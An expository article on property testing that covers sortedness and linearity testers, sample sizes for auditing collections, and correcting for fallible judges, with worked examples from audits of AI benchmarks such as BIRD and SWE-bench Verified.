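# Property testing: checking a large object by looking at a few places

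## What a random spot-check can establish

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how to judge a very large object by looking at a small part of it. The object may be a list of a billion numbers, a network, or the full table of what a program returns on every possible input. A checker looks at a few places, chosen partly at random, and decides whether the object has a certain property or is far from having it. Opinion polls similarly estimate frequencies from a sample. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, distinguishes property testing from polling by its focus on structure, such as the order of a list or the connections in a network, which a simple count of values doesn't capture.

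The field began with program checking, which runs a program on a few inputs to find out whether it computes the right function. In *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing*, Oded Goldreich traces the first result to Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, who published a test for linear functions in 1990. Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan defined testing for functions in a 1996 paper on polynomials. Two years later Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Dana Ron published the general theory, which covers objects of any kind, especially graphs, and treats testing as a computational problem in its own right.

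### Objects, distance and testers

The standard model treats every object as a function f on N places. A list is a function from positions to entries, and a network is a function from pairs of vertices to "linked" or "not linked". In a query, the checker chooses a place x and learns f(x). In a sample, the checker learns f(x) for a randomly chosen x. A property P is a set of objects, and an object has the property if it belongs to the set. For example, "sorted" is the set of all sorted lists.

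Two objects on the same places differ in some fraction of them, and this fraction is their distance, dist(f, g). The distance from f to a property is the distance to the nearest object that has it:

dist(f, P) = the minimum of dist(f, g) over all g in P.

If a list of 1,000 entries can be made sorted by overwriting 30 of them, but no fewer, its distance from sorted is 0.03. For a threshold ε, an object f is ε-far from a property P when dist(f, P) is greater than ε, and ε-close otherwise.

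How far an object is from having a property depends on how the object is written down. Goldreich gives an extreme case in which every object is stored in an error-correcting code, a redundant format in which any two different objects disagree in a constant fraction of places. Every object without the property is then far from having it, so the approximate question becomes the same as the exact one. A designer therefore has to choose the format before a value of ε means anything.

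A tester for P is a randomised algorithm that receives N and ε, may query f, and meets two conditions:

1. If f has the property, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3.
2. If f is ε-far from the property, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

Both conditions must hold for every object, including one that an opponent built to fool the test, as long as the opponent did not know the test's random choices in advance. The probability comes only from those choices. The query complexity is the number of queries the test makes in the worst case. The aim is to keep it far below N, and ideally independent of N.

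### The objects in between

Neither condition applies to an object that lacks the property but is ε-close to it. A correct tester may accept or reject such an object, and its answer may differ from one run to the next.

How much a tester can establish depends on the property. For example, half of all N-bit strings have an even number of ones, and checking this exactly requires reading every bit, because flipping any bit changes the answer. But this also means that any string with an odd number of ones can be fixed by flipping one bit, so every string is within distance 1/N of the property. For any ε of at least 1/N, a program that accepts every string without reading it is therefore a valid tester, although its answer gives no information about the string.

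The gap also makes the savings possible. For the property "more than half of the bits are ones", Goldreich proves that the acceptance probability of an algorithm with q queries differs by at most q/N between strings that just have the property and strings that just miss it. An exact decision therefore takes at least N/3 queries. If we exclude the borderline strings, a random sample whose size depends only on ε is enough.

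An acceptance is therefore evidence that the object is not far from the property, but not that it has the property exactly. A rejection does not show that the object is far, because the tester is allowed to reject close objects too. Anyone who needs close objects to pass has to use a tolerant tester, which needs more queries. Goldreich lists several situations in which an ordinary tester is still useful. Reading the whole object may be infeasible. Close objects may be good enough in practice, or easy to repair. Or the objects that occur in practice may all either have the property or be very far from it. The tester can also serve as a filter before a slow exact check, which saves time overall if bad objects are not too rare.

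### Errors, and how repetition lowers them

A tester has one-sided error if it never rejects an object that has the property. A rejection then proves that the object lacks the property, because the tester has found something that cannot occur in an object with it, such as two entries in the wrong order in a supposedly sorted list. A tester with two-sided error can wrongly reject an object that has the property or wrongly accept one that is far from having it.

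One-sided error is desirable, but for some properties it requires reading a large part of the object. Suppose a tester for "more than half ones" has read fewer than half of a string's bits and found only zeros. The unread bits might all be ones, which would give the string the property, so a one-sided tester must not reject. It therefore has to read about half of the string before it can reject even the string of all zeros. A two-sided tester estimates the share of ones from O(1/ε²) random places and accepts if the estimate exceeds (1 − ε)/2.

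This notation recurs throughout the subject. O(1/ε²) means at most some constant times 1/ε², Ω(1/ε²) means at least some constant times 1/ε², and Θ(1/ε²) means both. Õ works like O but also ignores logarithmic factors. These symbols describe how a quantity grows, not how large it is. O(1/ε) covers both 2/ε and 2,000/ε, so anyone limited to a certain number of queries also needs to know the constant.

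Testers also differ in when they choose their queries. An adaptive tester chooses later queries based on earlier answers, while a non-adaptive tester fixes them all beforehand and can send them in one batch. A non-adaptive tester can always simulate an adaptive one by including every query that any sequence of answers could lead to, but this may require exponentially more queries. For example, replacing ten adaptive yes-or-no queries can take 1,023 non-adaptive ones.

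The 2/3 in the definition is a weak guarantee. Suppose a one-sided tester with error 1/3 checks 1,000 lists, of which 100 are sorted and 900 are ε-far from sorted. It accepts the 100 sorted lists and, on average, up to 300 of the far ones, so three in four of the accepted lists could be bad. If the error is reduced to 1%, the tester accepts up to nine of the far lists on average. The 2/3 describes the procedure and does not give the probability that an accepted object is good, which also depends on what share of the objects were good before testing.

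Many testers repeat a basic test that never rejects an object with the property and rejects an ε-far one with some small probability of at least ρ. The tester runs this test k times with fresh randomness and rejects if any run rejects. The chance that all k runs fail to reject an ε-far object is at most (1 − ρ)^k, which is at most e^(−ρk). With k = 2/ρ, this last bound is e^(−2), or about 0.135, which is below 1/3. Raskhodnikova calls this the Witness Lemma in *Sublinear Algorithms Lectures 1 and 2*. Reducing the error to δ takes ln(1/δ)/ρ runs, so for ρ = 0.01 an error of 1/3 takes 110 runs and an error of 1% takes 461.

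With two-sided error, a single rejection does not prove that the object lacks the property, so the checker has to take a majority vote over several runs. The error still falls exponentially with the number of runs, but more slowly. A one-sided tester needs five runs to reduce an error of 1/3 to below 1%. For a two-sided tester, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value) guarantees that 83 runs are enough. If a basic test rejects good objects at some fixed rate and far ones at a rate only ρ higher, the number of runs Goldreich gives grows as 1/ρ².

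All of this takes ρ as given, and ρ depends on where the basic test looks.

### A worked example: is the list sorted?

A list of numbers is sorted if no entry is larger than the one after it. The natural basic test picks a random entry and compares it with the next one.

Checking random neighbouring pairs can miss that a list is far from sorted. In the list N/2+1, …, N, 1, …, N/2, each entry in the left half is larger than the entry N/2 places to its right. These N/2 pairs have no entries in common, so any repair must overwrite at least one entry in each, and the list is at distance 1/2 from sorted. But the only neighbouring pair out of order is N followed by 1, which the test picks with probability 1/(N − 1). For a list of a million entries, a 2/3 chance of rejection would take about 1.1 million repetitions, which is more work than reading the whole list.

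Comparing two random positions works well on a list with swapped halves, since about half of all pairs there are out of order. It works poorly on the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, …, in which neighbours are swapped. This list also has N/2 separate bad pairs, so its distance is also 1/2, but those are the only bad pairs among N(N − 1)/2, and a random pair is out of order with probability 1/(N − 1). Drawing one larger sample and comparing every pair in it helps, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. Rubinfeld and Tam (2024), in *Sublinear Time Algorithms Lecture 13*, say this takes about √N samples. For this list with a million entries, some 1,500 samples give a 2/3 chance of finding a pair out of order.

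Running both pair tests together does not solve the problem. If we cut a sorted list of a million entries into blocks of 1,000 and swap the two halves of each block, the distance is still 1/2, but only about 1 in 1,000 neighbouring pairs and 1 in 2,000 random pairs are out of order. A checker that runs both tests in every round needs more than 700 rounds. Out-of-order entries can be any number of places apart, so a good test has to make comparisons at every scale, from neighbours to opposite ends of the list.

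Binary search does exactly that. Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999), in *Spot-Checkers*, who call the choice of distribution on the pairs crucial, proposed the following round:

1. Pick a position i at random and query its entry, x_i.
2. Search for the value x_i as if the list were sorted: look at the middle entry, go on in the left half if x_i is smaller and in the right half if it is larger, and so on.
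3. Reject if the search does not arrive at position i.

The checker handles repeated values by comparing entries as (value, position) pairs, so that no two are equal. Every search in a sorted list then succeeds, so the test has one-sided error.

Suppose the eight entries are 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, and the round picks the 4, at position 3. The search starts at position 4, finds a 3, turns right because 4 is larger, and never reaches position 3. The searches for 2, 6 and 7 also miss their entries, so four of the eight searches fail and a round rejects with probability 1/2.

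To prove that this works on every list, call a position good if the search for its entry succeeds. Take two good positions i < j. Their searches start at the same middle entry and end at different positions, so they must diverge. Let k be the last position that both searches visit. Since the searches end at i and j, we have i ≤ k ≤ j. The comparisons at k then give x_i ≤ x_k ≤ x_j, with at least one of the inequalities strict. So the entries at good positions are in order from left to right.

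Replacing every bad entry with the nearest good entry to its left (or with the first good entry in the list, if there is none to its left) produces a sorted list. So if at most εN positions are bad, the original list is ε-close to sorted. An ε-far list must therefore have more than εN bad positions, and a random i hits one of them with probability greater than ε. Hence ρ is at least ε, however the list is disordered.

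Each round takes 1 + ⌈log₂ N⌉ queries, by the count in Goldreich's *Lecture Notes on Testing Monotonicity* (2016), and 2/ε rounds suffice, for a total of O((log N)/ε). With a million entries and ε = 1%, that is 200 rounds of 21 queries, or 4,200 in all, which is 0.42% of the list. With a billion entries and the same ε, the total is 6,200 queries. The searches need not be adaptive, because the places that a successful search for position i visits depend only on i, so the checker can list them all beforehand.

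One comparison per round can be enough, so the twenty or so that a search makes do not explain why it succeeds where the failed tests did not. *Sublinear Algorithms Lecture 2* (Raskhodnikova, 2025) presents a test that compares two entries per round, as the failed tests did, but draws the pair from a fixed set of at most N log N "shortcuts", arranged so that a path of at most two shortcuts joins any two positions. Call an entry good if every shortcut containing it is in order, and bad otherwise. Any two good entries are in order because every shortcut on the path between them is in order, so an ε-far list has at least εN bad entries. Each out-of-order shortcut accounts for at most two bad entries, so there are at least εN/2 out-of-order shortcuts. The table gives the chance that one round rejects, for lists of a million entries at distance 1/2.

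| One round of the test | Halves swapped | Neighbours swapped | Halves swapped within blocks of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbouring pair | 1 in 999,999 | about 1 in 2 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Uniformly random pair | about 1 in 2 | 1 in 999,999 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Random shortcut pair | at least 1 in 80 | at least 1 in 80 | at least 1 in 80 |
| Binary search | at least 1 in 2 | at least 1 in 2 | at least 1 in 2 |

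The first three rows each use two queries per round and differ only in which places they query. If the pair of positions is badly chosen, even a million queries establish very little.

For lists of arbitrary numbers, any tester for sortedness needs Ω(log N) queries, and Raskhodnikova gives Θ(log(εN)/ε) as the best known bound. If every entry is 0 or 1, Goldreich's tester uses O(1/ε) queries, whatever the length. It reads the list at regular intervals of εN/2 to locate the switch from zeros to ones to within one interval, then checks random positions for misplaced bits. For ε = 1%, this takes about 420 queries.

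The binary-search test was originally meant for checking sorting programs, but a program that returned the same number a million times would pass every round, because its output is sorted. Ergün and colleagues therefore add a second test, which draws random items from the input and looks each one up in the output by binary search. A constant number of these searches is enough to detect that a large share of the items is missing.

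## Checking items one by one: how many to sample

The sortedness test had to compare entries because no single entry can be out of order by itself. Many checks are simpler. A reviewer can recognise a wrong translation or a faulty exam question without looking at any other item. The property is then "no item is bad", and the distance from it is the share of bad items. The tester only has to decide how many items to draw at random.

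### What a clean sample shows

If a share ε of the items is bad, one random draw exposes a bad item with probability ε, so the repetition rule for one-sided testers applies with ρ = ε. A checker who wants m independent draws to miss the problem with probability at most δ needs

(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ, for which m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε is enough.

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the simple formula gives 300 items, and solving the inequality exactly gives 299.

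The same calculation limits the share of bad items when a sample contains none. If more than about 3/m of the items were bad, a random sample of m items would include a bad one with probability of at least 95%, since ln 20 is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 operations. After 100 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 2%.

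The 1% limit holds only if the sample has no faults. One faulty item among 299 raises it to about 1.6%. A checker who repairs that item and reports the other 298 as a clean sample claims more than the sample supports.

### Why fewer looks cannot be enough

Choosing the places more cleverly does not reduce the number of looks needed. Suppose an opponent scatters the bad items at random. Every answer is "good" until the checker finds a bad item, so it learns nothing about where to look next. Whichever m different places it checks, it has the same probability of missing all the bad items, which in a large collection is close to (1 − ε)^m. A checker that never rejects a clean collection therefore needs about 299 looks to detect a 1% share of bad items with 95% probability. For the equivalent problem of recognising a string of zeros, *A Survey of Quantum Property Testing* (2013) states that non-quantum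 testers need Θ(1/ε) queries.

Fischer (2024), in *A basic lower bound for property testing*, proves a similar lower bound for every property that some objects have and others are far from having. Suppose an object U is at distance α from the property, and V is the nearest object that has it. Then U and V differ in αN places. Changing V to match U in only εN of those places gives an object at distance exactly ε from the property. If this object were any closer to the property, U would be closer than α.

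If a checker makes q queries, some set of εN places among the αN receives a query with probability at most qε/α. An opponent who knows the method puts the changes there. If no query lands on a change, the checker treats the altered object exactly as it treats V. But it must accept V with probability at least 2/3 and the altered object with probability at most 1/3, so its queries must hit a change with probability at least 1/3. This requires q to be at least α/(3ε), which is 17 queries when α = 1/2 and ε = 1%. Some properties, such as sortedness, need many more.

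### Measuring the share of faults

Estimating how many items are bad takes far more work than detecting that some are. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of bad items in a random sample differs from the true share by more than g with probability at most 2e^(−2mg²). Setting this equal to δ gives

m = ln(2/δ)/(2g²).

For a margin of one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, this comes to 18,445 items.

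| Share to detect, or margin of the estimate | Items to detect that share | Items to estimate any share within that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 185 |
| 5% | 59 | 738 |
| 1% | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,844,440 |

Making the threshold ten times smaller multiplies the detection sample by ten, but making the margin ten times smaller multiplies the estimation sample by a hundred. Hoeffding's formula is also conservative, because it holds for any true share of bad items. For a margin of one percentage point, the usual normal approximation gives about 9,600 items if half are bad and about 380 if 1% are. A small pilot sample can give a rough estimate of the true share.

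Neither formula contains N, the size of the collection. Each draw hits a bad item with probability ε, whether the collection holds ten thousand items or a billion. Drawing without replacement helps slightly, since removing a good item raises the share of bad ones among the rest. To detect a 1% share of bad items with 95% probability, a checker needs 225 items out of 500, 258 out of 1,000, 294 out of 10,000 and 299 out of a million. Serfling (1974) proved a corresponding bound for averages, which tightens as the sample becomes a larger part of the whole. Bardenet and Maillard (2013) later improved it in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*.

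### Judges who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the checker recognises every bad item it examines. Suppose instead that it catches only a fraction TPR of the bad items (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the good ones (the false positive rate).

If the judge misses some faults, a random draw exposes a fault with probability ε × TPR, so a judge who catches 80% of faults needs 373 items where a perfect one needs 299. A larger sample can make up for misses only if every kind of fault has some chance of being caught. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic judge for benchmarks that ask models to turn questions into SQL, the standard database language. Four language models each write a query, and the system uses their disagreements with the reference answer to decide whether that answer is wrong. It caught 127 of 134 plain SQL errors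 but only four of seven cases in which the database itself was inconsistent, because all four models were querying the same flawed data.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good items, a checker who samples 299 items and rejects at the first flag will reject 95% of collections with no bad items. A better reviewer can fix this by rechecking each flagged item, about three per 299 in this case. That removes the false alarms but not the misses, because nobody rechecks the items that passed.

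When the aim is to estimate the share of faults, the checker can correct for both kinds of mistake. If e is the true share, the judge flags on average TPR × e + FPR × (1 − e) of the items. Solving for e gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

e = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Zhou and colleagues applied it to the 1,534 development tasks of BIRD, a widely used SQL benchmark. They first checked 200 random tasks by hand and found 68 wrong reference answers, or 34%. Their system flagged 62 of those 68 (a TPR of 0.91) and 15 of the 132 correct ones (an FPR of 0.11). It flagged 42.8% of the full set, and the correction lowers the estimated error rate to about 39%, with a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 45%.

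The automatic judge added little precision here. By the normal approximation, the 200 hand-checked tasks alone give an interval from about 27% to 41%, only slightly wider than the interval that uses the judge. By the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), about three quarters of the variance in the corrected estimate comes from using only 200 labels to measure the judge's error rates. With the same 200 labels, the margin would still be about five points either way even if the judge graded an unlimited number of tasks.

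Uncorrected scores can also distort comparisons between two models. Lee and colleagues consider a judge who passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. On average, this judge scores a model with 50% accuracy at 60% and one with 95% accuracy at 87%, which shrinks the gap from 45 points to 27. The correction restores the 45-point gap only if the judge errs at the same rates on both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to justify any calibration set that they share between models.

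*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats the related task of certifying that a failure rate is below some threshold α. With a fallible judge, the flagged share has to be below FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, less an allowance for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. With the error rates from BIRD and a threshold of 5%, the limit before the allowance is 15%. For 10,000 judged items and the same 200 hand labels, the allowance is about 4.3 points, so the flagged share must be below 10.7%. But this judge flags 11% of items even when all of them are sound, so a collection with no failures would fail the test more often than it passed. Most of the allowance comes from having measured the false positive rate on only 132 sound items, so hand-checking more sound items would reduce it. If that costs too much, it can be better to drop the automatic judge. Feng and colleagues show that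 for weak enough judges, the small human-labelled sample alone is the more powerful test.

Human labels contain mistakes too. The two doctoral students who labelled tasks for Zhou and colleagues agreed on 86% of them before professors settled the rest. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), pairs of physics doctoral students disagreed on 56 of 196 questions. A correction based on such labels can make the automatic judge match the reviewers, but it won't remove mistakes the reviewers share.

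### Items that fail together

The formulas assume independent draws. Suppose a checker saves effort by picking 30 web pages at random and reading ten sentences from each. If every sentence on a bad page is faulty, the 300 sentences count as only 30 independent draws. If 1% of pages are bad, the checker misses all of them with probability 0.99^30, or 74%, instead of 5%. Drawing 300 sentences independently from the whole collection avoids the problem, even if the faults are clustered.

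An accurate overall estimate may not show where the faults are. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited 205 single-language collections from five large sets of web text, reading up to 100 random lines from each. In one set, mC4, 92.7% of sentences were correct when languages were weighted by size, but only 72.4% when they were weighted equally. More than 63% of random draws from the whole of mC4 would come from its eight largest languages, which are nearly faultless. Checking the small languages therefore requires sampling each one separately.

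That takes little reading. The audit covered between 0.00004% and 0.002% of the sentences in each set, yet it found 15 collections without a single correct sentence in the sample. If none of 100 sampled lines is correct, the 3/m rule puts the share of correct sentences in that collection below about 3%. In one of the sets, reviewers who didn't know the language agreed with proficient speakers on only 79% of right-or-wrong judgements. This matters for a collection that is about 50% correct, but much less for one near zero. The averages across languages are less reliable, because Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately favoured the smallest collections and languages for which they could find speakers.

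### Samples that are not random

An auditor who checks where faults are likely will find more of them per hour, but the share of faults found there does not represent the share in the whole. For BIRD, Zhou and colleagues added 109 tasks to their random sample. The maintainers had later changed the reference queries for these tasks in ways that altered the results, and all 109 tasks turned out to be wrong. In the combined set, 56% of the reference answers are wrong, compared with 34% in the random sample. The automatic judge also appears more accurate on the combined set, where 91% of the tasks it flags are really wrong, compared with 81% in the random sample, but only because a larger share of the tasks are faulty.

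Readers need the same care with OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, scored by running tests on the model's code. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found 59.4% of the 138 materially flawed, often because the tests required details missing from the problem statement.

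That is 82 problems, so the audit shows only that at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. The 59.4% rate shouldn't be extended to the whole set, which would give 297 flawed problems, because the audited problems were selected from those that models failed, and tests that reject correct solutions cause such failures. The other 362 problems may also include flawed ones that models solved. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen material about them in training.

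Checking a random sample of the 362 would have narrowed this down with little work. If 59 sampled problems had all been sound, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 362 were flawed. That would mean at most 18 more flawed problems, putting the flawed share of the whole set between 16% and 20%.

Selection can also limit the kind of error that an audit can find. The reviewers in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* looked at 250 questions on which the grader had rejected the model's answer, so they could find correct answers it had rejected but not incorrect ones it had accepted. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research problems in mathematics, four doctoral students chose which problems they knew well enough to review. Of their 138 reviews, 95.7% gave top marks for clear notation. Familiar problems may well be more clearly written, so the figure could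 be too high for the whole collection.

Checking every item avoids the need to choose a sample size. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the June 2026 revision of a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. A random sample of 100 would have estimated that share to within about eight percentage points, but it would not have shown which of the other 250 problems needed repair. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though people had not yet checked those flags.

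Even a review of every item can miss errors. Three experts independently screened every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and at least 82 flawed ones remained. BIRD's maintainers ran an expert review in 2025 that left 47 of the 68 errors in the random sample unchanged. The small sample made it possible to measure how many errors the review had missed, which the review alone could not show.

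## Checking that a function is linear or a low-degree polynomial

Linearity, like sortedness, depends on how values relate to one another. Take a function f that turns a string of n bits into a single bit. It is linear if

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y,

where + adds bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. The linear functions are exactly the parities. Each parity has a set S of positions and outputs 1 if the input has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. There are 2^n parities, and on any input except the all-zero string, half of them output 0 and half output 1. A single value of f at such an input therefore never shows that f is not linear.

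The values on the n strings that contain a single 1 determine a linear function, so a checker can query f at those n places, work out which parity f would have to be, and then compare f with that parity on random inputs. This takes n queries before the comparison starts. Also, if f is a parity except for one wrong value among those n, the checker computes a different parity, which disagrees with f on about half of all inputs.

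### Three queries per round

The test by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, later an ingredient of probabilistically checkable proofs, needs no candidate. One round works as follows:

1. Pick two n-bit strings x and y independently and uniformly at random.
2. Query f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Reject if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y).

A linear function passes every round, so the test has one-sided error. The two-bit function that outputs 1 only on the input 11 is not linear, and it fails some rounds. With x = 01 and y = 10, its values at x and y are 0 but its value at x + y = 11 is 1, so the test rejects. This happens for six of the 16 pairs, so the rejection probability is 3/8. The function's distance from linear is 1/4, because it differs from the constant 0, which is linear, on one of the four inputs, and no linear function is closer.

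A round rejects f with probability at least dist(f, linear), for every f and n. If f is at distance 0.1, the probability that 30 rounds all accept it is at most 0.9^30, or about 4%. These rounds use 90 queries in total, whether f has 20 input bits or 2,000.

### The proof by Fourier expansion

Mihir Bellare and colleagues published the proof of this bound in the mid-1990s. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (Khot and Mittal, 2025) describes the proof as one of the early uses of Fourier analysis for functions on bit strings.

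The proof first replaces the output 0 by 1 and the output 1 by −1, so that F(x) = (−1)^f(x). Adding bits then becomes multiplying signs. The parity with set S becomes χ_S(x), which is 1 if x has an even number of ones in S and −1 if it has an odd number. The Fourier coefficient of F at S is

F̂(S) = the average of F(x)χ_S(x) over all x.

The product F(x)χ_S(x) is 1 where the two functions agree and −1 where they differ, so its average, F̂(S), is 1 minus twice the distance between f and that parity. The coefficient is 1 when f is the parity and 0 when they agree on exactly half of the inputs. The distance from f to the nearest linear function is therefore (1 − M)/2, where M is the largest coefficient.

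Two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the average of χ_S(x)χ_T(x) is 0 unless S = T. If we treat each function as a list of 2^n numbers, the 2^n parities are perpendicular vectors in a space of 2^n dimensions. Every F is therefore a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way, with the Fourier coefficients as weights:

F(x) = Σ F̂(S)χ_S(x), summed over all sets S.

This is the Fourier expansion, which O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* introduces as a polynomial with up to 2^n terms. If we square it and average over x, the products of different parities cancel, leaving only the squared coefficients. Since F(x)² is always 1, the squared coefficients add up to 1 (Parseval's identity). The two-bit function above has coefficients 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2.

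A round accepts exactly when F(x)F(y)F(x + y) = 1, so its acceptance probability is 1/2 plus half the average of this product. Substituting the expansion for each factor produces a sum over triples S, T, U, in which each term contains the average of χ_S(x)χ_T(y)χ_U(x + y). Because χ_U(x + y) = χ_U(x)χ_U(y), that average splits into one over x and one over y. The first is 0 unless S = U, and the second is 0 unless T = U. Only the cubes remain:

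Pr[accept] = 1/2 + 1/2 · Σ F̂(S)³ ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 · M · Σ F̂(S)² = 1/2 + M/2 = 1 − dist(f, linear).

For the two-bit function, the cubes add up to 1/4. The acceptance probability is then 5/8, which matches the count of pairs.

At small distances the test rejects more often than this bound guarantees. Suppose f differs from its nearest linear function on a fraction D of the inputs, and call those inputs wrong. A round rejects exactly when an odd number of its three queries are wrong. Each of x, y and x + y is uniformly random, and any two of them are independent, so two given queries are both wrong with probability D². The rejection probability therefore lies between 3D − 6D² and 3D. The lower limit is at least 0.24 for D from 0.1 to 0.4, and beyond that the Fourier bound is higher. So 11 rounds, or 33 queries, are enough to reject any function at distance 0.1 or more with 95% probability. The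 method that first works out a candidate parity needs n + 29 queries.

### The older proof, and how to repair a function

The original proof by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld constructs the linear function that f is close to. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fairly weak logical system can carry out this proof. Without the small error terms that the system adds, the argument runs as follows. Suppose a round rejects with a small probability t. For each input x, let g(x) be the majority value of f(x + r) + f(r) over all strings r.

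1. *Nearly all votes on x agree.* The votes of two random strings r and s can differ only if f(r) + f(s) or f(x + r) + f(x + s) differs from f(r + s). Each of these is a failed round on random inputs, so it has probability t. Two random votes therefore differ with probability at most 2t, which means that at least a share 1 − 4t of all votes match the majority.
2. *g is linear.* Fix x and y. For a random r, the vote of r on x, the vote of r on y and the vote of y + r on x + y all match their majorities, except with probability at most 12t. If t is below 1/12, at least one such r exists. Adding the first two votes cancels f(r) and leaves f(x + r) + f(y + r), which is exactly the third vote. So g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y).
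3. *f is close to g.* For random x and r, the vote of r on x equals f(x) except with probability t, and equals g(x) except with probability 4t. So f and g differ on at most a share 5t of the inputs.

For a function at distance 0.1, this guarantees a rejection rate of only 2%, so guaranteeing a 4% error would take 157 rounds, compared with 30 using the Fourier bound. But the voting argument also works for polynomials of higher degree. *Algorithmic and Analysis Techniques in Property Testing* (Ron, 2009) presents the tests for linearity and low degree together as examples of one "self-correcting approach".

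Self-correction is useful in its own right. Suppose f is at distance D from a linear function g, and a user who needs g(x) picks a random r and computes f(x + r) − f(r). (For bits, subtracting is the same as adding.) Both x + r and r are uniformly random, so f differs from g at each with probability D. *Relaxed vs. Full Local Decodability with Few Queries* (Grigorescu, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) states that the answer is therefore g(x) except with probability at most 2D. This holds for every x, including those where f(x) is wrong.

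At D = 0.1, one vote is wrong at most 20% of the time, and the majority of 11 independent votes is wrong at most about 1.2% of the time. This guarantee is better than a coin flip only when D is below 1/4. In that range, the nearest linear function is also unique, because any two different linear functions disagree on half of the inputs.

### Functions that pass although they are wrong

Suppose a program with 40 input bits computes a parity correctly, except that it gives the opposite answer whenever the first 20 bits are all ones. It is wrong on more than a million inputs, but these are about a millionth of the total (1 in 2^20). A round rejects with probability at most 3/2^20, so 30 rounds reject with probability less than 1 in 11,000. A 95% chance of rejection would take about a million rounds, or three million queries.

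The test is working as intended here, since the program is extremely close to linear. But using the program's raw answers afterwards is dangerous, especially if somebody else chooses the inputs. Self-correction removes this danger by making two queries instead of one. Even on an input x that starts with 20 ones, f(x + r) + f(r) for a random r is wrong with probability at most 2/2^20. Comparing this value with f(x) also shows whether the program is wrong at x.

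Neither the linearity test nor self-correction detects a program that computes the wrong parity. A program that consistently adds up the wrong positions passes every round of the test, and self-correction then returns the wrong parity. The user has to check separately which linear function the program computes, and can do so by reading the self-corrected values at the n strings with a single 1.

### Polynomials of higher degree

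Linear functions are a special case of polynomials. To test for a higher degree, let the inputs and outputs of f be numbers from a finite field, a set of q numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. If q is prime, the remainders after division by q form such a field. A polynomial has degree at most d if no term multiplies more than d variables, counting repetitions.

The test by Rubinfeld and Sudan looks at f along a random line:

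1. Pick a random point x and a random direction h.
2. Query f at the d + 2 points x, x + h, x + 2h, …, x + (d + 1)h.
3. Reject if no polynomial of degree at most d in one variable fits all d + 2 values.

Along a line, a polynomial in n variables becomes a polynomial in one variable, and its degree does not rise. If the degree is at most d, the values at d + 1 points on the line determine that polynomial, so the test can check whether the value at one more point agrees with it. For example, suppose d = 2 and the points are evenly spaced. If the first three values are 1, 4 and 9, the fourth must be 16. In general, four such values a, b, c, e fit a polynomial of degree at most 2 exactly when a − 3b + 3c − e = 0.

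The field must be large enough for the line to have d + 2 different points. For a prime q, this means q ≥ d + 2. On a shorter line, a polynomial of degree d can fit any values, so there is nothing to check. If the field's size is a power of 2, d must be below q/2, and the test must use d + 2 different multiples of h, because h + h = 0 in such a field. For example, with q = 256, the polynomial x^128 · y^128 has degree 256. On every line it reduces to degree 128 or less, because squaring a sum in this field gives the sum of the squares and t^256 = t for every t. It would therefore pass every round of a line test for degree 128.

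For prime q ≥ d + 2, a majority-vote argument shows that a round rejects with probability at least half of the smaller of dist(f, degree d) and 1/(d + 2)². If f is at distance 0.1 from the cubics, each five-query round rejects with probability at least 2%, so 157 rounds, or 785 queries, reduce the chance of wrongly accepting f to at most about 4%. This query count doesn't depend on the number of variables, because each round tests f only along a line, which is one-dimensional however many variables f has. It does depend on the degree, because some polynomial of degree d fits any values at any d + 1 inputs, so a tester that never rejects a polynomial of degree d needs at least d + 2 queries.

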